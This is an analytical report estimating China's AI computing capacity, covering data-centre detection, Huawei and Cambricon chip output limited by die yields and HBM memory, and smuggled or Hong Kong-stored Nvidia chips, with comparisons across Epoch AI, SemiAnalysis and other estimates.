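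Moving fans show that a building is running, but not how much of its capacity is in use. Average power use at the sites in Epoch AI's database is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, because chips sit idle or need maintenance. An analyst who works from an electricity bill instead of the cooling equipment will therefore underestimate the number of chips unless they correct for this. Thermal cameras might help to distinguish heavily used halls from lightly used ones. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that records heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, fine enough to distinguish neighbouring buildings.

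Some large AI data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips without fans that are easy to see from above, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings. Epoch AI expects this design to become less common as chips produce more heat. Water-cooled chillers are often indoors too. A substation next to a data centre may supply other buildings.

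Small sites are the largest gap in coverage. Epoch AI generally includes a site only if it will have at least 100 MW of IT power when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. A 50 MW building full of 910Cs would hold about 24,000 H100e, and 40 such buildings would exceed Huawei's total output in 2024 and 2025. Smaller AI clusters can also share a building with ordinary servers, where their cooling equipment doesn't stand out.

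The database probably misses a larger share of sites in some countries than in others. Most of the sites it lists are American, partly because many American local governments put building and air-quality permits online. Adding up the sites by country would therefore exaggerate the American lead. Satellite images are more useful for checking individual sites, such as the planned campuses in the Emirates that TRG Datacenters counted as existing capacity.

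### Why national gigawatts are a poor guide

A simpler approach is to compare the total power of each country's data centres. In the SemiAnalysis report *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted more than 1,000 facilities in China, building by building, with a total power of over 24 GW. SemiAnalysis puts the United States at 56 GW at the end of 2026, the rest of the Asia-Pacific region at about 15 GW, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa together at about 14 GW.

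The American lead depends heavily on what is compared. The electricity figures below come from *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026), and the shares of AI capacity are Epoch AI's estimates from customs records.

| Measure | China | United States | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 (trillion kWh) | 10.6 | 4.4 | China, 2.4 to 1 |
| Data-centre power (GW) | Over 24 | 56 | United States, 2.3 to 1 |
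| Share of world AI capacity added since 2022 | About 10% | 72% | United States, about 7 to 1 |

Data-centre power also runs the ordinary servers behind websites, banks and office software, so converting all of it into AI chips overstates AI capacity. China's official total for September 2026 is equivalent to 2.6 million H100s. At Horinger's 2,100 watts per H100e, that capacity would need about 5.5 GW, less than a quarter of the country's 24 GW of data-centre power, or about a third if the 24 GW includes cooling. If 910Cs used all 24 GW, their capacity would be more than 11 million H100e, over four times the official total.

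Many Chinese data centres are also partly empty. Everlyn and colleagues attribute this to Chinese landlords building mainly for small customers, which left the country with too much ordinary space and too little for AI. Cottier and Bye report that AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so an empty hall built for ordinary servers can't simply be filled with AI servers.

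Differences between chips widen the gap further. If every Chinese site were as efficient as Horinger and every American one as efficient as Colossus 2, and AI used the same share of the power in both countries, an American lead of 2.3 to 1 in power would become 5.8 to 1 in H100e. This is close to the 7 to 1 from customs records, but the assumptions are crude, because China has many Nvidia chips and many American sites use more power per H100e than Colossus 2.

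Even the power totals are uncertain. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ fifteenfold. ByteDance, which occupies about a fifth of the country's completed capacity, is private, and several of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange, so none of them has to publish the accounts that analysts use elsewhere. Some of the disagreement may also come from whether estimates count unbuilt sites. SemiAnalysis leaves out about 20 GW of projects with a completion date and another 30 GW that companies have only announced. Including both would triple its total to about 74 GW.

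National electricity generation is an even poorer measure of existing AI capacity, because extra electricity adds capacity only if there are chips to use it. Running 24 GW of data centres all year would take about 2% of the electricity that China generated in 2025, while 56 GW would take 11% of the American total. China can therefore more easily power inefficient chips, and it has fewer obstacles to building new sites. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely finish 100 MW data centres in less than a year. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that a new transmission line alone can take four to eight years in advanced economies such as the United States.

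## Estimating how many chips China makes

Analysts estimate China's chip production from the parts available to its factories, because customs records don't include the chips China makes for itself and satellite images of a building don't show who made the chips inside. Most of this work concerns Huawei, which Epoch AI assumes makes about 80% of China's domestically produced AI computing capacity.

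### Why Huawei's revenue is a poor guide

Huawei does not report its revenue from AI chips, so analysts can't divide that revenue by a price to estimate how many it sells, as they do for Nvidia. The few public figures come from unnamed sources. In spring 2026, the Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* put this revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025 and about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders already received for 2026.

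The estimated price of an Ascend 910C is $26,000, so $7.5 billion would buy about 290,000 chips. But most production estimates for 2025 are between 700,000 and 1 million. If Huawei sold 800,000 chips for that amount, the average price was only about $9,400.

Large customers may pay far less than $26,000, and the older 910B is a smaller chip. Huawei may also keep some chips rather than sell them. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei's cloud business planned to rent out clusters of Ascend 950s in China from 30 September 2026 and abroad from 30 November. Renting out chips brings in cloud revenue, which may not count as chip sales.

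### Counting the parts

A 910C needs two processor dies and eight 16 GB stacks of HBM. A 910B needs one die and four stacks. Output depends on whichever part runs out first:

chips from dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

chips from memory = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

output = the smaller of the two × share of packages that work

Yield is the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random on a wafer, yield shrinks exponentially as dies get larger:

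yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

In Epoch AI's example, a defect rate that left 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips working would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. The table applies that defect rate to Huawei's AI chips, using a standard approximation for how many dies fit on a 300 mm wafer.

| | 910C | 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one die (mm²) | 665 | 400 |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
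| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 51 |

Each wafer produces more than three times as many working 950 dies as 910C dies. The real yields are secret, and they may be higher because manufacturers can sometimes sell a die with its faulty parts switched off.

Suppose SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses 5,000 wafers a month for 910C dies, and Huawei gets 2 million HBM stacks that year. The year's 60,000 wafers yield 864,000 working dies, enough for 432,000 chips at two dies each. At eight stacks per chip, the memory is enough for only 250,000. If 80% of the packaged chips work, Huawei gets 200,000. Doubling the number of wafers would not increase output, while doubling the memory would raise it to about 346,000, the most that the supply of dies allows.

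Memory is also the tighter limit in practice. The SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) projected that China's main memory maker, CXMT, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. It estimated that this would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, while the available dies would be enough for more than 5 million.

One estimate put SMIC's capacity for its most advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. The same analysis says that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions" of Ascend dies per month. But 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size even if every die worked, so the intended figure is probably millions per year.

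Until 2026, foreign parts hid much of the shortage. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese companies also bought about 13 million HBM stacks before US controls on them took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the final month before that deadline.

### The disagreement over 2025

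In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Nvidia gave the government an estimate of 1 million, The Wire China reports. Estimates from Bernstein and SemiAnalysis were in between.

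In the table, each 910B counts as 0.32 H100e and each 910C as 0.81, except in Epoch AI's row, which gives the total Epoch published. Where a source doesn't give the mix of the two chips, the low end of the range assumes they are all 910Bs and the high end assumes they are all 910Cs.

| Estimate by | Ascends in 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Up to 200,000 | – | – | 64,000–162,000 |
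| Bernstein | 700,000 | 350,000 | 350,000 | 400,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 152,000 | 653,000 | 580,000 |
| Nvidia | 1,000,000 | – | – | 320,000–810,000 |

SemiAnalysis has only 15% more chips than Bernstein but about 45% more capacity, because it thinks Huawei had largely switched to the 910C.

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made wholly in China. Kessler did not say so; *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000". If "wholly" includes the memory, the count would be far lower than 200,000, because CXMT had shipped little HBM by September 2025. A count of chips with Chinese dies and memory from any country would fit the figure better.

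Such a count could explain the whole difference from SemiAnalysis's estimate. The other 605,000 chips would have needed at most 1.2 million foreign dies, or 1.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. Even if every Ascend made in 2024 used TSMC dies, about 2.2 million of those dies would have been left for 2025, which is more than enough.

But Patel and colleagues think that SMIC alone made enough dies in 2025 for about 1 million 910Cs, many of which had to wait for memory. If they are right, counting only Chinese dies would not bring the total down to 200,000, and the Commerce Department underestimated SMIC. Nobody has published how many finished chips contain dies from each manufacturer, so differences in scope could explain anywhere from almost none of the gap to all of it.

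The reported revenue also makes a total of 200,000 hard to believe, because each chip would have had to sell for $37,500, well above the estimated price of a 910C. The higher estimates are more useful for counting the computing power China gained in 2025, because a chip with a Taiwanese die works as well as one with a Chinese die. The lower figure is closer to what China could have made on its own.

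The number of 910Cs is the larger uncertainty. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 for 2025, half of Epoch AI's figure. With 200,000 910Bs, that would give Huawei about 310,000 H100e, far below Epoch AI's 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis's number because SemiAnalysis gives much more detail. If Bloomberg was right, Huawei entered 2026 with unused memory for about 300,000 more 910Cs than Epoch AI assumes, so an underestimate for 2026 would offset part of the overestimate for 2025.

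### Huawei's 2026 output by memory source

Epoch AI builds its estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 from the memory available for each model:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile, or saved by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 350,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
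| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 890,000 |

The capacities in the last column are calculated from the chip ratings and add up to about 1% more than Epoch AI's published figure of 880,000 H100e. Only the 240,000 chips in the third row use Chinese HBM.

The stockpile calculation starts with 13 million 16 GB memory stacks, or 208 million GB. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of this, about 166 million GB, and had used 122 million by the end of 2025. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work after packaging. Using smuggled memory in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs.

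The estimate of 280,000 depends heavily on Huawei's assumed share of the stockpile. It falls to 150,000 if Huawei got 70% and rises to 410,000 if Huawei got 90%. The smuggling estimate is even weaker. Epoch AI derived it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative.

For Chinese HBM, Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that turning a wafer into a finished chip takes five months and that Huawei gets 75% of the memory. Without the delay and the gradual growth, the estimate for 2026 would be four times as high, and Huawei would have enough Chinese HBM for nearly 1 million 950DTs.

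The 950PR accounts for half of the chips, but its number comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, not from a model of supply. In 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. They were too pessimistic because Huawei used slower memory in the 950PR, which it designed for reading prompts, a task where memory speed matters less.

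The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, which matches Epoch AI's total. The match is weak confirmation because half of Epoch AI's total is also based on Huawei's plans.

An earlier Bloomberg report can also look like a match, but its figure includes dies that Huawei already had in stock, as IEEE ComSoc notes. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including those for about 600,000 910Cs, according to The Japan Times. The 910Cs would use 1.2 million dies, leaving 400,000 for other models. That makes 800,000 to 1 million chips in all, depending on whether the other models have one die or two.

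### How a fourfold gap becomes a 25-fold gap

Nvidia's lead in capacity is its lead in chips multiplied by its lead in capacity per chip:

| 2026 output | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 to 1 |
| H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 to 1 |
| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 to 1 |

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), which summarises Epoch AI's work, rounds these figures to one-fourth of the chips, one-seventh of the performance and about one twenty-fifth of the computing power. The one-seventh figure compares Huawei's 950 with Nvidia's B300 in 4-bit arithmetic. Measured in H100e, the average Nvidia chip is 6.6 times as powerful as the average Huawei chip, but the ratio is that high only because some of Nvidia's chips are the much faster Rubins.

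Across Epoch AI's whole range of uncertainty, Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's, or one-seventeenth.

More memory alone would not close the gap. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, for an overall lead of nearly 200 to 1. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 to 1 by 2028 as CXMT expands. But Nvidia's chips should by then have nine times as much computing per gigabyte, so its overall lead would still be about 100 to 1.

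### Orders and deployments of the Ascend 950

Later reports show that the 950 is in use but do not give the number Huawei has made. The Financial Times reported that the 950PR entered mass production in March 2026 and accounted for most of the year's orders, and that Huawei planned to launch the 950DT in the fourth quarter. Huawei said at its annual conference that customers were using 950 supernodes commercially by mid-September.

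The expected revenue provides a rough check on growth. It rises by 60% from 2025 to 2026, while Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's capacity rise by 66%. Revenue per H100e would be about $14,000 in both years. This is a weak check on the level of output, because halving the capacity estimates for both years would give the same growth.

Huawei claims that customers have deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with 384 910Cs each, which would mean it has made at least 384,000 of the chips. Huawei could have reached that number by September 2026 under either Bloomberg's or SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025, so the claim doesn't show which estimate is more accurate.

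Orders are also a poor measure of output when a company can't fill them. At the same conference, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, should add more capacity than the number of chips suggests, because each would have nearly twice the rated speed of a 950. TechNode reports that Huawei has moved up the chip's release, with one version due in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third. A supernode with 4,096 of them is rated at 8 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second, so each chip would about equal one H100 at that precision.

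### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon is easier to study because it is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange and publishes its sales. Its annual report lists 127,673 units made and 117,436 sold in 2025. Nearly all its revenue comes from the Siyuan 590, but these counts also include small edge chips, which go into devices outside data centres.

To separate them, Epoch AI first estimated the price of an edge chip. The reported growth rates imply that Cambricon sold about 38,900 units in 2024. About 25,000 of these were Siyuan 590s, which leaves 13,900 edge chips. They brought in 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan each. Edge revenue in 2025 was 3.39 million yuan, which at the same price means about 7,200 chips:

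117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232 Siyuan 590s

The edge price has little effect on the result. Halving it gives about 103,000, and doubling it gives about 114,000.

The figure for 2024 is less certain, because Epoch AI treats all 25,042 units that Cambricon made that year as Siyuan 590s. Independent estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 support the figure. So does a report that ByteDance bought about 20,000 chips, or 80% of the total. That share is close to the 79% of Cambricon's revenue that came from its largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance.

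Dividing 2025 revenue of 6.48 billion yuan by 110,232 chips gives about 58,800 yuan ($8,500) per chip. That is just below the reported market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, as one would expect if large customers got discounts. At 0.26 H100e each, the chips add up to about 29,000 H100e, around 5% of Huawei's output.

Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Bloomberg. Epoch AI's memory assumptions make this look difficult. The Chinese HBM that Huawei does not get would supply about 85,000 chips with 80 GB each, the amount in a Siyuan 590. The rest of the foreign stockpile would supply at most 260,000 more, even if no other Chinese designer used it. To reach its target, Cambricon would need smuggled or slower memory, or a larger share of CXMT's output.

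### What totals limited to Huawei miss

If Huawei makes 80% of Chinese AI computing capacity, other companies made about 130,000 H100e in 2025 and will make about 220,000 in 2026. Cambricon accounts for less than a quarter of the 2025 figure. The rest comes from designers such as Alibaba, Baidu and Biren, for which there are no comparable public counts.

TrendForce estimates shares of China's AI server market, which Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports:

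| Chips from | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers such as Nvidia and AMD | 34% | 21% |
| Chinese chip suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chinese internet companies' own designs | 20% | 23% |

The internet companies' own chips make up 29% of the Chinese-designed part of the market in 2026 (23 ÷ 79), which alone is more than the 20% Epoch AI assumes for all companies except Huawei. Both figures can be right if these chips are slower than Huawei's, because market share doesn't measure computing capacity. TrendForce also groups chips by designer, so foreign factories may have made some of them.

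Spending gives another estimate. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026, according to the Financial Times. Subtracting Huawei's $12 billion leaves $9 billion, or 43%, for the others. Cambricon's chips cost about $33,000 per H100e in 2025, more than twice as much as Huawei's. The $9 billion would buy about 275,000 H100e at Cambricon's price, close to the 220,000 above, or about 660,000 at Huawei's.

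Nvidia's lead over all Chinese makers together would therefore be about 20 to 1, or 15 to 1 if the other designers' chips are as cheap per H100e as Huawei's. Sales figures may omit chips that internet companies make for themselves, and counting those would lower the ratio further.

### The case for much higher output

US officials have given some of the highest estimates. When the White House decided to allow H200 sales to China, it considered an estimate that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). Tom's Hardware contrasts this with Huawei's reported plan for 600,000. Nvidia told the US government that SMIC would be making several million 910Bs by 2027.

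Enough dies could probably be made for 3 million 910Cs, since SMIC is expanding and two more factories dedicated to Huawei were due to open in 2026. But that many chips would need 24 million HBM stacks, nearly twice the entire stockpile of foreign HBM, most of which Huawei had already used. The officials' estimate is similar to SemiAnalysis's figure for what Huawei could make if memory were unlimited.

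The next table shows what the high estimates would mean if they were right, with Nvidia's output fixed at 23 million H100e and "a few million" counted as 3 million.

| Huawei's output in 2026 | H100e | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million Ascends (Epoch AI) | 880,000 | 26 to 1 |
| 2 million Ascends with the same mix | 1.2 million | 20 to 1 |
| 3 million 910Cs (US officials) | 2.4 million | 9 to 1 |
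| 5 million 910Cs (dies only, SemiAnalysis) | 4.1 million | 6 to 1 |

The second row uses a scenario from the Council on Foreign Relations that puts Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, under assumptions the council calls "very aggressive." The council's scenario for 2025 was 800,000 chips. It described this as double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis's ordinary estimate was 805,000. Nvidia's forecast for 2027 is smaller when converted to H100e, because 3 million 910Bs would equal only about 1 million H100s.

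Huawei's Eric Xu says the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Outselling Nvidia there does not require very high output, because trade restrictions have shut Nvidia out of most of the market since its fiscal year 2025, when it sold $17.1 billion of chips in China. Huawei expects to sell less than that in 2026.

A better argument for higher output is that the 950PR needs no HBM. If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month for it, a third of its advanced capacity, the yields in the earlier table would give about 4.9 million chips a year. These would add up to 2.5 million H100e and cut Nvidia's lead to about 9 to 1. But SMIC may not have that much capacity for the newer process the 950 uses, and its yields on that process could be lower. Huawei reportedly planned for only 750,000 950PRs and was still short of chips in September, which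 suggests that something other than HBM was also holding back production.

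## Chips that are smuggled, stored or used from another country

Chinese companies also use foreign chips, many of which are hard to assign to a country. Smugglers have moved some into China in breach of US export controls. Others are stored in Hong Kong with a US licence but no Chinese import approval, and some run in foreign data centres that rent them to Chinese companies. Including all three groups can double the total for China.

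### Counting smuggled chips at both ends

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains how its researchers estimated that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025. They separately counted chips that left legitimate supply chains (diversion) and chips on sale in China's unofficial market (resale). Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two counts should roughly agree.

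The diversion count starts with allegations from US indictments and news investigations:

| Allegation | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 157,000 | 282,000 |

In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. In the second, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

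The researchers therefore lower the total to allow for false or overstated allegations, then raise it to allow for smuggling that nobody detected:

smuggled capacity = alleged capacity × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

A simplified version shows which input matters most. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips reached China, along with half of Megaspeed's and all of those in the smaller cases. That makes about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate, which lowers the figure to about 150,000. The result then depends on the detection rate:

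| Share of smuggling detected | Smuggled capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone could account for nearly the whole range. There is little evidence for that rate. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, influenced by detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It gives the top of its range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note. Using 60% would raise the first row to about 250,000.

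The resale count multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells, then divides by the share of smuggled chips that pass through such vendors (about 82%). For 2024, the researchers assume 38 to 150 vendors selling between 204 and 12,000 chips each, using ranges from CNAS (2025). Middle values of 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips, or about 145,000 after the division.

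Reporters supplied most of the evidence for these ranges. In mid-2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, while the New York Times found nearly 100 and spoke to 11. Some described orders of a few hundred chips and one described an order of 2,000, but nobody knows how typical those orders were. For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale simulation gives an estimate of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

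Epoch AI combines the two counts by taking a weighted average of their results in each round of the simulation. It gives more weight to the diversion count, but the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure because both counts have a few very high results, and averaging spreads their effect over more rounds.

Averaging the two counts also narrows the interval, to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e. This narrowing is justified only if the two counts are wrong for different reasons. But five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and both counts depend on what reporters and prosecutors find, so the true uncertainty may be wider.

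China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the country's total at the bottom of the range and more than half at the top.

### Other estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI compares its results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The last column shows capacity per chip.

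| Estimate by | Period | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 1.20 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 1.42 |

Over the two years, Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of their capacity is 47% higher because it thinks more of the chips were Blackwells. The Financial Times described the B200, a Blackwell chip, as the most sought-after and widely available smuggled chip in mid-2025, which supports the higher capacity estimate.

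The three estimates are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and the resale count above uses much of the same model. The CNAS figure was very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 17,000 to 772,000 chips.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied smuggling but has not published its own total. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, quotes "one estimate" of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. This could be the 466,000 chips in the table, but it is also close to ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e. If the estimate does count chips, at 1.42 H100e each they would come to about 640,000 H100e rather than 450,000.

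Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that the known cases set only a minimum, and that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden. Those shares correspond to detection rates of 50% and 10%, so his main doubt is about the detection rate, which also widens the range of the diversion count.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, reports a higher figure of more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. SemiAnalysis compares the GPUs that leave manufacturing countries with those installed in data centres outside China, and finds that many are missing. The public article does not give an end date for the total or a breakdown by chip.

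Converting 1.5 GW into H100e requires assumptions about which chips the smugglers moved and what the power figure covers. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 or H200 needs 1,472 watts of IT power and a B200 needs 2,080 watts. The chips alone draw 700 and 1,200 watts, respectively. The table counts a B200 as 2.5 H100e and assumes that cooling and other overheads add 40% to IT power.

| What the 1.5 GW covers | If all are H100s or H200s (H100e) | If all are B200s (H100e) |
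|---|---|---|
| The whole data centre, with cooling | 730,000 | 1.3 million |
| IT power | 1.0 million | 1.8 million |
| The chips alone | 2.1 million | 3.1 million |

The middle row is the most natural reading because data-centre companies usually state capacity as IT power. OpenAI's Abilene site has 864 H100e per megawatt of IT power, and at that ratio 1.5 GW would power 1.3 million H100e.

SemiAnalysis's figure is twice the median of 660,000, but the two estimates are probably for dates almost a year apart. If smuggling had continued at its estimated 2025 pace of 480,000 H100e a year, the 660,000 would have grown to about 1.1 million by the end of November 2026. The estimates may therefore differ much less than they seem to, although SemiAnalysis gives its figure as a minimum.

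### Trade records from Malaysia

Mirror data, two countries' records of the same trade, provide a check that does not depend on indictments or interviews. For 2024 and 2025, Juniewicz found $3.8 billion of servers in China's records and $0.6 billion in Malaysia's. At typical server prices, the $3.2 billion gap would buy 83,000 H100e in H100 servers or 157,000 in B200 servers.

The gap is 13 to 24% of the median smuggling estimate, which is large enough to matter but cannot confirm the total. Adding it to the total would count chips twice, because the diversion count already includes the chips missing from Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres.

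Part of the gap may be due to differences in how countries record trade rather than smuggling. China records the country where goods were made, as Nanos and colleagues explain, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to. If Malaysia follows Taiwan's practice, China would record a server made in Malaysia and sold through a dealer in Singapore as Malaysian, but Malaysia would record it as an export to Singapore. Some of the servers may also be ordinary ones that don't require an export licence.

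The same recording rule can hide smuggled chips. China records a server made in Taiwan as Taiwanese even if it spent months in Malaysia, so it would not appear in the Malaysian gap. It would appear in the gap between Taiwan's and China's records, which is far larger. Nanos and colleagues report that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China.

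Prices help to separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues report that the servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, and that the average jumped in 2026. A server with eight B200s costs about $409,000 at the typical prices used for customs estimates. Ordinary servers cost much less, so a shipment with an average in that range must consist mostly of AI servers.

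This trade was worth an estimated $11 billion or more in 2026. If all of it was AI servers that stayed in China, it would amount to 290,000 H100e in H100s or 540,000 H100e in B200s. The estimate for all smuggling in 2025 was 480,000 H100e, so the trade records somewhat support the assumption that smuggling did not slow much in 2026.

Seizures are a poor guide to volume. The servers that Malaysian officers seized in October 2026 were worth only 0.4% of the two-year gap. Fortune reports that Malaysia has required permits for shipments of US-made AI chips since 2025, which should at least improve records of legal exports. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted only the chips named explicitly in six months of government records, and it considers its count almost certainly too low.

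Direct sightings of chips inside China are even weaker evidence of volume. Crawford cites the security firm Lava, which found 32 of Nvidia's B300s at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. The chips may be elsewhere, since a customer can route traffic through another country. Chinese financing records also list up to 764 AI servers and computing modules, many of them in Shanghai, but do not identify the chips inside.

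### H200s waiting in Hong Kong

The main source on the stored chips is AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. It reports a stockpile of about 600,000 H200s. The US government had allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, but the Chinese government had not approved large imports because it wants its companies to rely less on American technology.

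The number of chips shrinks at each stage between a US licence and a working Chinese data centre:

| Stage | Date | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| US government approves sales of Nvidia and AMD chips | December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 |
| H200s in storage in Hong Kong | Early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200 purchases that China might approve | Reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s that reached Chinese internet companies | By early November 2026 | About 10,000 each for several companies |

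Crawford says the first figure comes from records that a US House committee released. Treating the approvals as deliveries would credit China with more than 800,000 H100e that it probably didn't have. If "several" companies means five, they had received about 50,000. Reuters also heard of small quantities arriving by indirect routes.

Prices on the mainland suggest that few chips had got through. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A large supply of legal H200s would have pushed the price down.

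Each H200 counts as one H100e, so the stockpile is nearly as large as the median estimate of all chips smuggled through 2025. It belongs in a count of chips shipped towards China but not in a count of working chips. It is harder to decide whether to include it in a count by ownership, because Reuters did not report whether Chinese customers had already paid for the chips. If China let all of them in, they could eventually add about 23% to its official total for September 2026.

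Chinese companies have also ordered graphics cards that most counts leave out. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards for over $35 billion. These cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with US export rules. If each had a TPP just under the main export threshold of 4,800, the order would equal about 900,000 H100e. That figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, and the cards may not all be delivered. Still, counting only chips sold for data centres could miss a large addition to China's capacity.

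### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by allocating each vendor's sales among its customers. It treats Google's TPUs as owned by Google, Amazon's Trainiums as owned by Amazon, and Huawei's Ascends as Chinese-owned. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia doesn't disclose how much each of its largest cloud customers spends, only that together they provide about half of its data-centre revenue.

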